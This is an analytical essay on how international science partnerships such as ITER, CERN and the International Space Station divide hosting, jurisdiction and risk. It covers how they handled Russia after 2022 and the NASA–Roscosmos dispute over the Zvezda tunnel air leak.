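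France has shown little sign of misusing this power. The 2022 refusal concerned real defects, and the resulting delay was costly for Europe, which pays the largest share. But a regulator under political orders could find plausible safety reasons to stop work, and the other members would struggle to prove it had another motive.

The ITER treaty distinguishes between France, the host state, and Euratom, which it calls the Host Party. Council decisions on matters under Article 14 need Euratom's consent, so the other six members cannot vote to loosen the safety rules. In return, Euratom is the only member that can never withdraw. If it left, the others would own a reactor on the territory of a non-member. The Headquarters Agreement lasts as long as the treaty, so France cannot end it with two years' notice, as Switzerland could end its agreement with CERN.

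ITER's members are better protected than CERN's in another respect. A court can try an ITER employee for an official act only if the ITER Council unanimously waives the employee's immunity. Any member government can therefore shield its own nationals from such a trial, even if they are guilty.

When the experiments end, ITER has up to five years to put the reactor into an agreed condition. It must then hand the reactor to France, along with a fund to pay for dismantling it. France must still use the technology only for peaceful purposes and report to the members that contributed to the fund. If a change in purely French rules raises the cost before the handover, France pays the difference.

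### Cadarache against Rokkasho

Despite these obligations, ITER's members competed hard to host it. Canada, Euratom, Japan and Russia began negotiating in November 2001, and China, the United States and South Korea joined in 2003. Canada, which had offered a site in Ontario, withdrew in December 2003. The remaining six parties had to choose between Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. China and Russia favoured the French site, while the United States and South Korea favoured the Japanese one. Europe and Japan each backed their own site, so the vote was tied three to three.

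This stand-off lasted eighteen months. A reactor brings construction work, skilled jobs and experience that is hard to get any other way, so neither side wanted to concede without getting something in return. But the host was also to pay half of the construction cost.

On 28 June 2005, ministers meeting in Moscow chose Cadarache. The European Commission credited an understanding between Europe and Japan about what the host and the non-host would each receive. Japan gained four things:

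- Europe would support a Japanese candidate for Director-General.
- Europe would give Japanese suppliers part of the work it had promised to provide, worth about 10 percent of the construction cost.
- Japan could have more of the staff posts than its 10 percent share of the cost would justify.
- Europe and Japan would each put €339 million into joint fusion projects in Japan, known as the Broader Approach.

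Japan received a very generous share of the work. It would pay for 10 percent of the reactor, but its industry could supply about 20 percent, while Europe would pay for 50 percent and supply about 40. The joint projects brought another €678 million of research to Japan, and Europe paid for half of it. The promise of extra staff posts benefited Japan much less, because it does not fill even its ordinary share.

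The two sides could divide contracts, posts and money, though not the site itself. Agreeing on what the host and the loser will each receive before naming the host also helps, because a government that might lose has a reason to make the loser's package a good one. It is hard to know how much this mattered in 2005, because the negotiators may already have guessed who would win.

Europe and Japan were friendly and disagreed over who would benefit from the reactor. Neither seriously feared that the other would seize it. If they had been enemies, Japan would have been harder to compensate, because extra contracts would not have protected it against a host that denied it access.

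### Jurisdiction on the space station

The International Space Station has no host state, so its partners had to decide whose law would apply aboard. Under their agreement, reproduced by the Government of Canada, each partner keeps jurisdiction over its own modules and nationals, so the authority of two countries can overlap. When an American enters a Russian module, for example, Russia has jurisdiction over the module and the United States has jurisdiction over the American.

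If the American damaged the Russian module on purpose, the American authorities would have the first claim to prosecute. Russia could prosecute only after consultations, and only if the United States agreed or failed to promise to take up the case itself.

The partners avoided most lawsuits by waiving claims against one another for damage. If a European cargo craft accidentally hit a Japanese laboratory, Japan would pay for its own repairs. The waiver also binds the partners' contractors, but it does not cover deliberate damage or a person's own claim for injury.

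Each partner in the International Space Station has the right to reach it in its own spacecraft, if the craft is compatible. No government can therefore legally close the station to the others. A partner without a crewed spacecraft still has to ask another partner for a seat, so in practice this right benefits the United States and Russia most.

Much of the work of running the station happens on the ground, however, where the partners do have host states. A Russian specialist needs American permission to visit Houston, and the partners promised to ease such visits only "subject to" their own laws. Switzerland made CERN a stronger promise. An American ban on Russian visitors would not break the agreement, although it would make the station harder to run.

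### Comparing the sites

Two rivals sharing a laboratory that holds confidential records from both could put it on one rival's territory, in a neutral country, or at twin sites, with a complete copy in each rival's country. They could also try to do without a host state, as on the space station.

| Site | What a host could seize | What it could watch | What it could switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
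| One rival's territory | The whole laboratory, including the other side's records | Visitors, deliveries, power use and outside cables | Everything |
| Neutral territory | The same, but with less reason to | The same, and it could tell either rival | Everything |
| Twin sites | The copy on its own territory | Activity around its own copy | Its own copy |
| No host | No host, but each partner controls its own part | Its own part and traffic through its own network | Its own part, which may stop the others' |

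Putting the laboratory on one rival's territory is the cheapest choice if that rival already has suitable buildings and staff. It is also the most one-sided, because the other rival would have to rely on immunities that the host could ignore in a crisis, when the host would most want the records.

A neutral host has the same physical control over a site as a rival host would, but less reason to use it. The founders of IIASA chose Austria for their East–West institute, and SESAME's members put their laboratory in Jordan. The rivals would still have to worry about each other, because a small country may be unable to keep out a great power's spies or resist its threats. A neutral country may also take sides later, and a laboratory with heavy equipment would be hard to move.

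With twin sites, a state that seized the copy on its own territory could lose access to the other, and both rivals would still have a working laboratory. But each host would have years of private access to its own copy, and if the two copies began to give different results, each government could accuse the other of altering one. Two copies also cost roughly twice as much as one, which is reasonable for computers and records but not for a fusion reactor.

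CERN's largest machines cross the border between its two host states and need both sides to work, so having two hosts does not give CERN a duplicate site. If each of two hosts had a 2 percent chance of closing its site in any year, independently of the other, a single machine across the border would have about a 4 percent chance of being stopped (1 − 0.98²). With two complete copies, all work would stop only if both hosts closed their sites in the same year, a 0.04 percent chance (0.02²). The risk for real rivals would be higher than 0.04 percent, because a government that lost access to one copy would probably retaliate by closing the other.

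Avoiding a host state altogether is usually impractical. Putting a facility in orbit is far too expensive for most purposes, and a ship on the high seas would still sail under one country's flag and need to use some country's ports.

Whichever site they choose, the members can reduce the host's power by installing their own generators, encrypting the data that leaves the building and keeping copies of important records elsewhere. A generator might keep a laboratory running through a dispute of a few days, and encryption would make the outside cables much less useful to a spy. The host could still stop new staff at the border, and the people already inside would eventually need food and fuel.

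## After Russia's invasion of Ukraine: CERN, ITER and the space station

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, CERN, ITER and the partners in the International Space Station each had to decide whether to keep working with Russia. CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024. ITER kept Russia as a full member, and in June 2026 it signed a new agreement with one of Russia's main nuclear institutes. Russia threatened to leave the space station but has since agreed to stay until 2030. Many of the same European governments take part in all three projects, so how strongly the members disapproved of the war can't alone explain why the outcomes differed.

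### How CERN ended its agreement with Russia

CERN's Council first acted on 8 March 2022, suspending Russia's observer status and ruling out new collaborations with Russian institutions. Losing the status had little effect on Russia, because its physicists worked at CERN under a separate cooperation agreement, which stayed in force.

Harsher measures followed on 25 March. The CERN Council's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records that CERN's managers had by then suspended all exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia. The Council endorsed this and barred CERN from accepting anyone new from a Russian institute. Russians who already held CERN passes could keep working.

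In June 2022 the CERN Council announced that it intended to end the agreement when it expired in late 2024, according to CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* (2022). The experiments had more than two years to prepare, and the Council could still change its mind if the war ended.

CERN could let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse without having to show that Russia had broken it. CERN (2023) explained that its cooperation agreements run for five years and renew for another five unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire. The Russian agreement expired on 30 November 2024, so CERN had until the end of May to give notice.

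The agreement renewed automatically, however, so the governments that wanted to end it had to win a vote, which they did on 15 December 2023. The Council does not publish its votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN* relayed a report in The Geneva Observer that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland had abstained. CERN then had 23 member states, so at most 17 voted to end the agreement. If ending it required two-thirds of all members, the threshold was 16, and two more abstentions would have kept the agreement going until 2029.

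### The exception for Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, has its own agreement with CERN and has worked with it since 1957. It is an intergovernmental organisation with 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia. Its formal structure resembles CERN's, but nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its employees come from Russia, according to public records cited in Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

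The Dubna agreement was due to renew automatically on 27 January 2025, under the same five-year rule. In March 2024 the Council did not reach the two-thirds majority needed to end it. Germany's abstention was decisive, according to T-invariant's *Window to the West* (2024).

When the Council voted again in June, Meduza reported that 13 of the 23 members wanted to end the agreement, three short of the 16 they needed. Many of the others abstained, and only Hungary clearly opposed the break, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. László Lengyel, who represents Hungary on the Council, said he simply wanted to continue a research collaboration that worked well.

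The agreement survived because it continued by default. If it had instead needed a two-thirds vote to be renewed, it would have ended, because 13 members were against it and at most ten could have voted for renewal. The break with the Russian institutes would have happened under either rule.

The Dubna institute still takes part in CERN's work, but the restrictions of March 2022 remain, according to *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a CERN help page for scientists. The two organisations can't start new joint projects, and only Dubna scientists who were already involved with CERN can participate, so the group will shrink as people retire or change jobs. A CERN spokesman described the relationship as symbolic. If the agreement renewed for the usual five years, it runs until January 2030, and CERN's next chance to give notice is in the summer of 2029.

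Some Russian physicists had hoped to keep working at CERN by taking a second post at Dubna. Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute and an ally of President Putin, helped prevent this. Many of the Russians at CERN worked for his institute or its affiliates, and Meduza reported that he forbade them to use Dubna to return to CERN. In March 2024 he called the break with CERN a "gift" to Russia because it would bring trained people home.

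### What CERN lost

About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before the invasion, including several hundred from Dubna. By September 2024, CERN's coming break with Russia affected fewer than 500 people in a community of about 17,000, according to a CERN spokesman in Dawn (2024). Whether scientists could stay depended on their employer, not their nationality, so a Russian who worked for a German university could stay.

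CERN's managers and experiment teams helped Russians find jobs at institutes in other countries, which let CERN keep some of the people it needed most. They gave priority to those essential to running the equipment and those who would be in danger at home. Some had signed statements against the Russian government. About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States. Many of the others had lived near CERN for years and had to leave because their visas depended on their work there. Roughly 100 doctoral students kept access to CERN's data for a year so they could finish their theses.

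Russia's money was easier to replace. Russia had been paying about 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, or 4.5 percent of the cost of running the experiments at CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. CERN's member states took over these payments. Russia had also promised equipment for a major upgrade of the accelerator and its detectors. CERN's spokesman valued this equipment at 40 million francs, and Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research, valued it at 50 million. CERN agreed to cover the shortfall.

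Expertise was harder to replace, because the people who build a detector know things about it that they never write down. The experiments spent more than two years moving tasks from Russian teams to others. Mnich thought this had mostly worked, but added that "there may be exceptions where science will suffer".

The spokesman expected the loss of Russian equipment to cause no delay. In 2024 CERN planned to start the upgraded accelerator in 2029, but the date is now 2030, according to 孙 (2026), in *欧洲核子研究中心与中国机构签约，机制性对话重启*. Russia's departure may not be the reason, because technical problems had already delayed the new detectors five months before the Russians left, according to the CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024).

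CERN has remained open to other outside partners. In November 2026 it renewed a memorandum with a group of 25 Chinese universities and institutes, whose teams help build detectors and accelerator parts.

### The argument among physicists

Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's main experiments for a French research agency, wanted CERN to stop working with the Russian institutes and Dubna. She argued that they supported the war and did military research. By her count, Dubna worked with at least 78 Russian institutes that were under foreign sanctions for acquiring or trying to acquire goods for the Russian military. Putin's visit to Dubna in June 2024, a week before the Council's vote, strengthened her case.

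Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's representative on the Council, went further and called Dubna a back door for Russian spies. CERN replied that its research is peaceful and open. The spying argument is weaker than Hryn'ova's because CERN publishes its results. A visitor could still learn useful unpublished techniques in electronics or magnet design, though.

Gerson Sher spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union and its successors, but he supported the break with Russia. He believes in science as a form of diplomacy, but thinks it has to stop during a "hot war". He expects relations to resume when the war ends.

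Hannes Jung, a retired German particle physicist, disagreed. He helped found Science4Peace in 2022 to defend cooperation, and he valued the Dubna agreement because it kept a channel open. Hundreds of Russian physicists who worked with CERN had signed a letter against the invasion, and the break punished them along with the institutes that had endorsed the invasion.

Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist in Hamburg who grew up in Dubna, worried most about students. As a student he had attended a summer school that CERN and Dubna ran together, and found it inspiring. Without such opportunities, he said, young Russians might go to China or use their skills for the Russian military.

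There is little evidence yet about where the physicists went. One physicist at Dubna told T-invariant that he knew dozens of people who had left for Germany and the United States, and none who had left for China. His account covers only his own acquaintances, but it casts doubt on Kovalchuk's claim that the break would bring Russia's physicists home.

The two sides disagree partly about what CERN's ties could achieve. Breaking them was never likely to affect the war, since particle physicists have little influence over Putin. Hryn'ova's argument does not depend on such an effect, because she objected to helping institutes that supported the war. Jung's argument is about the long term and can be judged only if CERN and Russia try to work together again.

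### ITER kept Russia

ITER could not copy CERN, because its treaty has no clause for expelling a member. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* requires every party to ratify an amendment, so the other six members can't add such a clause without Russia's consent. They would also need Russia's consent to end the treaty early. General treaty law can let the other parties unanimously exclude one that seriously breaks the treaty itself, but Russia was still meeting its obligations to ITER after it attacked Ukraine.

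Any ITER member except Euratom has been able to withdraw since October 2017, when a ten-year bar ended. A member that gives notice leaves at the end of the following financial year, between one and two years later. It would still owe its share of the construction cost and, if it left once the reactor was operating, its share of the dismantling cost. Russia would therefore save little by leaving now, and would lose its vote.

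Euratom can neither expel Russia from ITER nor leave the project. The European Union has suspended Russia from its main research programmes (Andersen, 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*), but it has to share ITER's council with Russia. Alice Teodorescu Måwe, a Swedish member of the European Parliament, complained about this in a written question to the European Commission. She wrote in *Russia’s involvement in ITER* (2025) that excluding one party would in practice endanger the whole project. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a member can leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

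Russia also kept its veto. In 2023 Britain, then one of Ukraine's main suppliers of weapons, was considering a new formal link with ITER. The link needed Russia's approval, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

The sanctions could still have ruined the project by stopping Russian parts or payments. In its *2021 discharge* for the European Domestic Agency (May 2023), the European Parliament warned that Russia's obligations to ITER created a risk of delays and extra costs. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, says Russia is responsible for 25 of ITER's systems. They include a large ring-shaped magnet, panels for the inner wall, and much of the electrical equipment that feeds and protects the magnets.

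Russia has kept supplying parts for ITER. In June 2026 Russian engineers finished installing three sets of gyrotrons, devices that heat the plasma with microwaves, according to Life.ru's *Росатом установил три важнейших элемента реактора ИТЭР во Франции* (2026). Russia has also delivered the first of four facilities for testing the large plugs that fill the openings in the reactor vessel. The second was due to leave for France this winter, and the last two by the end of 2029, according to Rosatom's *Getting Ready for Tests at ITER*. ITER's construction manager praised the first facility for its quality and on-time arrival. Rosatom, which published this praise, has an interest in it, but ITER has not blamed Russia for the project's main delays.

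ITER has since gone beyond what the treaty requires. On 4 June 2026 its Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, signed an agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, where Soviet scientists built the first reactor of ITER's type in 1954. According to ITER (2026), the two will exchange scientific information, do joint research and train young scientists. Kovalchuk, who had called the break with CERN a gift, signed for the institute. He may object less to cooperating with ITER because Russia has a vote and a veto there.

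Six weeks later, a delegation from the institute came to the ITER site to discuss the details. One proposed subject is plasma disruptions, which are sudden losses of control over the hot gas that may damage the reactor's walls. Russia's science minister arrived the next day with a delegation of 20 that included Dubna's director (ITER, 2026).

The head of Rosatom said in February 2026 that nobody questioned Russia's place in ITER (www1.ru, 2026), but members of the European Parliament had questioned it the year before. Olena Lapenko, of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, wants a much more open debate. In *The unpeaceful atom*, Lapenko (2026) argues that Europe made a hard decision at CERN and should at least discuss one at ITER. The lack of an expulsion clause explains why Russia still has a seat on the ITER Council, but she is right that it does not settle every question. Nothing in the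 treaty obliged ITER to sign a new agreement with Kovalchuk's institute.

### The space station's unsigned promise

It was Russia that threatened to break up the space station partnership. When the United States announced sanctions in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, publicly asked who would save the station from falling on America or Europe if they blocked cooperation. That July his successor, Yuri Borisov, announced that Russia would leave "after 2024".

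Neither man gave formal notice. Borisov set no date, and in the same month the two agencies agreed to exchange seats on their spacecraft. In 2023 Russia committed to the station until 2028, two years less than the other partners.

Leaving the space station would have been legally easy, because the 1998 agreement among the governments allows any partner to withdraw at any time with a year's written notice. The partners are supposed to try to agree on terms before the withdrawal takes effect, but the departing partner can leave even if they fail. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a partner.

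The negotiators did plan for one departure, Canada's. If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian robotic arm, and must hand over drawings, software and spare parts on request. Russia has no such duty, although the station depends far more on Russian engines than on the arm. Russia was unlikely to agree to give NASA its engine designs, for the same reasons that both countries were so careful about sharing technical data.

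NASA would have needed far more than a year to replace the whole Russian segment. In June 2022 an American cargo craft raised the station's orbit, which showed that NASA had at least a partial alternative to the Russian engines. Russia would have lost a great deal too, because its cosmonauts have no other station to run until the one it plans to build is ready.

In July 2026 Dmitry Bakanov, the head of the Russian agency, announced that Russia would stay on the space station until 2030 (The Moscow Times, *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030*, 2026). NASA confirmed his account. The two sides agreed despite a continuing dispute over air leaks in the Russian segment.

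Russia and the United States agreed to keep working together on the space station until 2030 but signed no documents, according to Звезда's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026). Even if Russia had signed, it could still have withdrawn with a year's notice, so NASA is relying mainly on Russia's continued interest in staying. There is some basis for this, because the same interest kept Russia in the partnership in 2022, when relations were at their worst.

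### Why Russia stayed in ITER and the station

These outcomes may have depended on whether the other members had a legal way to exclude Russia, how hard Russia would have been to replace, and whether separation would have been physically dangerous.

| Partnership | Legal way to exclude the partner | Difficulty of replacing it | Danger from separation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russian institutes | Yes, by not renewing | Fairly low | Little | Ended in 2024 |
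| CERN and Dubna | Yes, by not renewing | Probably low | Little | Continues with restrictions |
| ITER and Russia | No | High | Little | Continues and has grown |
| Space station and Russia | No | Very high | High | Continues |

Whether Russia stayed broadly matched whether the other members had the legal power to remove it. CERN's members could end their agreement with Russia and did. The members of ITER and the space station had no such power, and Russia stayed. But the Dubna case shows that legal power is not enough, because the members who want to use it must also win the vote.

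CERN also did not wait for its legal power before it acted. Its managers stopped exchanging money, materials and staff with Russia within a month of the invasion, when the agreement had more than two and a half years to run. European governments could have tried something similar at ITER, with France refusing visas to Russian engineers or the European Union blocking Russian deliveries. Either step might have broken the ITER treaty, but governments sometimes break treaties when they care enough. The missing clause made it easier for them to do nothing, and gave Jørgensen a good answer to critics.

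The difficulty of replacing Russia helps to explain why the other ITER members did not try harder to exclude it. At CERN, the other members could take over Russia's payments for a few million francs a year, but at ITER they would have had to find new manufacturers for unique components. In TASS's *West unable to exclude Russia from ITER project*, Leonid Khimchenko, the deputy director of Russia's ITER agency, said that the treaty does not allow exclusion and that Russia's equipment would be very hard to replace. He has an obvious reason to exaggerate Russia's importance, but Teodorescu Måwe, who has no such reason, also thought the project might not survive without Russia.

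EUROfusion, the consortium that coordinates fusion research in Europe, shares many of its people with ITER, but it applied sanctions to Russian organisations after the invasion. European fusion scientists could therefore cut ties with Russians in one project while continuing to work with them at ITER. This suggests that the scientists' own attitudes were not what kept Russia in ITER. It doesn't show whether the treaty or the Russian components mattered more, since neither tied EUROfusion to Russia.

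A case from space research suggests that dependence does not always keep partners cooperating. In 2022 the European Space Agency was about to launch a Mars rover on a Russian rocket, with a Russian landing platform. It ended the cooperation even though it had no replacement for either, and had to reschedule the launch for 2028. But it kept working with Russia on the space station. Ending the joint Mars mission delayed Europe by years and cost it a lot of money, but it endangered nobody.

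The station may have been different because of the physical danger. If the partners separated badly, they could lose control of a very large spacecraft with people aboard. But danger can't be necessary for a partnership to survive, because ITER's survived and nobody would be hurt if Russia stopped sending it parts. The danger is also hard to distinguish from the difficulty of replacement, since losing the Russian engines would be much less dangerous if NASA had a complete substitute.

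The members' politics may also matter. CERN's voting members are nearly all European, while ITER includes China and India, which have not joined the sanctions on Russia. Even if ITER had an expulsion clause, Russia would probably have kept its place if expulsion required the consent of all the other members. This explanation fits the space station less well, because all of Russia's partners there have imposed sanctions on it.

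Three cases cannot show which of these causes mattered most, because they tend to occur together. Governments are more likely to demand protection against expulsion when they supply something essential. ITER's negotiators made Russia both hard to expel and hard to replace, so the partnership's survival fits either explanation. The Dubna, EUROfusion and Mars cases help a little to separate the causes, but they differ from the main cases in many other ways.

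ITER may provide a better test, around 2030, of whether the treaty or the other members' need for Russian components has done more to protect Russia. By then Russia should have delivered most of its components, so the other members will need its factories less, while the treaty will protect it as much as before. If they begin to exclude Russian staff or ignore Russia's objections, that would suggest the components had protected it more. They would still have a reason to keep Russia involved, because it is due to pay a tenth of the operating cost.

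The cases are also little evidence of what happens when a partner is determined to leave. Russia wanted to stay in ITER, and it did not carry out its threats to abandon the station. The United States and Russia were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine but did not fight each other directly, so nobody knows whether either partnership would survive a war between its members.

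## The space station air leak: partners who disagree about a measurement

In July 2026, NASA and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, agreed to keep the International Space Station running until 2030, but they still disagreed about whether one part of it was safe. Air has been escaping through tiny cracks in the Russian segment since 2019. NASA fears that the cracked metal could suddenly give way, while Roscosmos sees no threat to the crew. The two agencies have shared metal samples, welds and Russian investigation reports, so missing data is unlikely to fully explain the dispute.

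### The tunnel and its leak

The cracks are in a short tunnel, known by its Russian abbreviation PrK, at the rear of the Zvezda module. Zvezda, which Russia launched in July 2000, contains engines, life support and crew quarters. The tunnel connects Zvezda's main cabin to a port where uncrewed Progress ships deliver cargo. The tunnel has a hatch at each end, so the crew can seal it off and go on living in the rest of the module.

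The agencies took about a year to find the leak. Pearlman (2020), in *ISS*, reproduced NASA's updates from the search. In August 2020 the three crew members spent a weekend in the Russian segment with the station's hatches closed so that controllers could see which module was losing pressure.

Engineers can measure the leak in the tunnel the same way. The cosmonaut Sergey Ryzhikov once reported that the pressure in the sealed tunnel had fallen from 723 to 685 millimetres of mercury, or about 5 percent, according to Behind the Black's *Despite permanent repair of crack, air still leaking from Zvezda*. To turn this into a leak rate, engineers also need to know how long the drop took and how much air the tunnel holds. If the tunnel held 5 kilograms of air and the drop took six hours, it would be losing about 1 kilogram a day.

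The 2019 and 2024 figures below come from NTD's *NASA Flags Cracks in International Space Station Tunnel* (2024), and the June 2026 figures come from the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026).

| Date | Air lost per day |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 0.5 kg |
| February 2024 | 1.1 kg |
| April 2024 | 1.7 kg |
| June 2025 | Tunnel holding pressure after repairs |
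| March 2026 | None, according to NASA |
| Shortly before 5 June 2026 | 0.5 kg |
| 5 June 2026 | 0.9 kg |

The peak in April 2024 was more than six times the leak rate NASA plans for across the whole station, as Behind the Black's *Air leak in Zvezda module on ISS increased significantly in 2024* (2024) noted. The loss was still small. The station holds roughly 1,200 kilograms of air, so about 0.14 percent of it was escaping each day. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told Billings (2026), in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks*, that the supplies aboard could easily replace the lost air. He worried that a small crack could suddenly become a large one. He considered this unlikely, but it could destroy the station and kill the crew.

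Cosmonauts have spent years finding cracks and covering them with sealant. In January 2022 Roscosmos said it had identified the "last air leak" in the module, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Leak on the International Space Station Is Growing*. Two years later the leak was three times as large as in 2019. The tunnel held pressure after more repairs in 2025, but NASA postponed a private mission to the station while it investigated a new pressure reading, according to Behind the Black's *Axiom manned mission delayed further because of new Zvezda leaks on ISS*.

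### Two explanations for the cracks

The agencies' technical teams have investigated the cause together, and a joint commission, made up of NASA's advisory committee for the station and a Russian council of experts, reviews the results. In November 2024 the commission's American chair, the former astronaut Bob Cabana, reported that the teams disagreed about the cause and about how serious the consequences might be, according to *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS*. The Russians thought the most probable cause was metal fatigue from tiny vibrations. NASA thought several causes were probably acting together, including air pressure, stresses left in the metal, and the metal's surroundings.

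Fatigue means that many small loads, each harmless alone, gradually lengthen a crack. A pump that shook the metal 50 times a second would load it more than four million times a day. Corrosion can crack metal without any vibration if the metal is under steady stress, as ITER's engineers found in their cooling pipes. The air inside the tunnel puts its walls under steady stress because there is a vacuum outside.

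The right remedy depends on the cause. If a pump is causing the cracks, the Russians could run it less and keep using the tunnel. If the cause is corrosion under stress, the cracks may grow whenever the tunnel is full of air, even with every pump switched off. Cabana explained in Newswav's *International Space Station Module Cracking Persists Despite Successful Air Leak Fix* that NASA was worried about how long the tunnel stays pressurized.

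Both agencies could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about the danger, because the leak rate measures how much air escapes through the wall, not how much strength the wall has left. A long crack under fresh sealant may leak less than a short one that nobody has found.

They also disagreed about who had to prove what. Cabana said in 2024 that the Russians believed the tunnel was safe to use but could not prove it to NASA's satisfaction, and that NASA believed it was unsafe but could not convince the Russians. Even with the same test results, engineers can disagree about whether to close a tunnel if some require proof that it is safe and others require proof that it is dangerous.

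### How NASA rated the danger

NASA scores the likelihood and impact of each risk to the station from one to five. In 2024 it gave the tunnel leak the maximum score on both. But *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024) also reported that NASA's own station engineers and their Russian counterparts did not consider the leak an immediate risk to the station's structure. When the auditors published the scores that September, NASA played down the concern and said the leak had recently shrunk, according to SpaceNews. So the disagreement was not simply between a cautious NASA and a confident Roscosmos.

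NASA had its own reason to be optimistic, because it wanted to keep using the station. In November 2021 its Office of Inspector General recommended that NASA identify and reduce the risk from the cracks before agreeing to extend the station's life. NASA accepted this only in part, and the White House announced the extension to 2030 a month later. Congress then required NASA to brief the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which evaluates NASA's safety record, on the cause of the cracks. The panel can advise NASA but has no authority over Roscosmos.

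Roscosmos told NASA it was confident it could close the tunnel before the leak reached an untenable level, but in 2024 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that the two agencies had not agreed on what that level was. Suppose NASA would have closed the tunnel for good at a leak of 2 kilograms of air a day and Roscosmos at 5. At 3 kilograms, NASA would have thought Roscosmos reckless, and Roscosmos would have thought NASA was giving up a useful port too soon.

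Permanently closing the tunnel would leave the station with one fewer cargo port, and the station would need more propellant to hold its altitude and orientation. Losing the port would affect Russia most directly, because Russian cargo ships use it, while a rupture could endanger everyone aboard. This difference may be part of why the agencies found it hard to agree on a limit. Even an agreed limit would have protected the crew only if the leak grew noticeably before the metal broke, and NASA feared a sudden failure.

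### The alert of 5 June 2026

On 25 March 2026 Joel Montalbano, NASA's acting head of space operations, told a committee of the House of Representatives that the leaks had stopped. The joint commission met in Houston the same month. The teams had narrowed the cause to two candidates, fatigue from pump vibrations and corrosion cracking, according to *Eliminating air leaks did not remove the problem of cracks* (2026). The commission agreed on further tests, but its American and Russian members still disagreed about how severe the problem was.

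A Progress ship docked at the rear port on 27 April. Pressure began to drop again on 1 May while cosmonauts were unloading the ship, according to Starlust's *Russian segment of the International Space Station has begun leaking again* (2026). In the first week of June, the Russian controllers noticed that the leak had grown and identified new places where air might be escaping.

Roscosmos decided to attempt a more extensive repair on Friday 5 June. The plan involved cutting a bracket to reach a suspected leak, and NASA thought this could increase the risk to the surrounding structure. *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* (2026) reports that at 9:03 a.m. Eastern time, controllers in Houston told five of the seven people aboard to enter the docked Crew Dragon capsule so that they could leave quickly if necessary. The five were three Americans, a French astronaut and the Russian Andrey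 Fedyaev. Two other Russians, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov and Sergei Mikaev, stayed out of the capsule to do the work, with their Soyuz available for escape at the other end of the station.

About two hours later Roscosmos put off the repair to take more measurements, and the five went back to work. The Russian account of the morning was much calmer. Roscosmos said the cosmonauts had found two possible leaks, sealed the first with a layer of the compound Germetall-1, and were preparing to seal the other, according to Interfax's *Two air leaks detected in ISS' Russian segment* (2026). Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026) reported that Roscosmos saw "no threat to crew safety or onboard systems".

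Billings suggested that the order to shelter might have come from a misunderstanding between the two control centres. That may have contributed, but NASA's worry about the bracket is enough to explain the order.

### Separate decisions

Neither agency waited for the other's agreement that morning. Roscosmos chose to start work on its own module and later to stop, and NASA decided where the people in its care should wait. The partnership's rules usually work this way, since a partner can decline to apply a contested decision to its own elements. NASA has the final say in an emergency and might have tried to use that authority to forbid the cut, but it moved the crew instead and said afterwards that it "strongly supported" the Russian decision to pause.

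The agencies fly each other's astronauts, which made it harder to divide the crew by nationality. Fedyaev had arrived in the Dragon, so he sheltered there with the rest of its crew. The American Chris Williams had arrived in the Soyuz with Kud-Sverchkov and Mikaev, but NASA sent him to the Dragon.

NASA had already introduced a milder version of the same precaution. Whenever cosmonauts open the tunnel, the crew close the hatch between the Russian and American segments, with everyone on their own side. If the tunnel broke, the closed hatch should keep the air in the American segment. The joint commission agreed in 2026 to continue this practice, even though its members disagreed about how dangerous the tunnel was. The Russians also keep the pressure in the tunnel low when they can, which reduces the load on the walls, according to cislunarspace.cn's *ISS Zvezda Module Cracking Remains Unresolved*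 (2026).

These precautions let each agency act on its own estimate of the danger. NASA could protect its astronauts without first getting Roscosmos to concede that its module was unsafe. Roscosmos's cosmonauts took the greater risk because they worked beside the cracks, which suggests that the agency believed its own assessment.

But the arrangement could disrupt a good deal of work, because it divided the crew whenever the tunnel was open, and early in 2024 cosmonauts needed about five days to empty most of a cargo ship. It also did little to protect the people on the Russian side, and closing the hatch could not guarantee that the station would survive a rupture.

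### A port with its hatches closed

In July 2026 the heads of the two agencies discussed what NASA called "a PrK resolution", according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*. NASA gave no details, and the agencies still disagreed about how severe the leaks were.

By late October the partners had apparently decided to stop sending people through the tunnel to unload cargo. Wicho (2026), in *Una pertinaz fuga de aire deja prácticamente fuera de servicio*, cited Anatoly Zak, a journalist who specialises in Russian spaceflight, and noted that there had been no official announcement. Under the new plan, a Progress ship first docks at one of two other Russian modules, Poisk or Rassvet, where the crew can unload it. It then moves to the rear port, where the hatches stay closed while it pumps fuel and water into the station and raises the station's orbit. The next ship, Progress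 MS-36, was due to dock at Poisk on 26 November.

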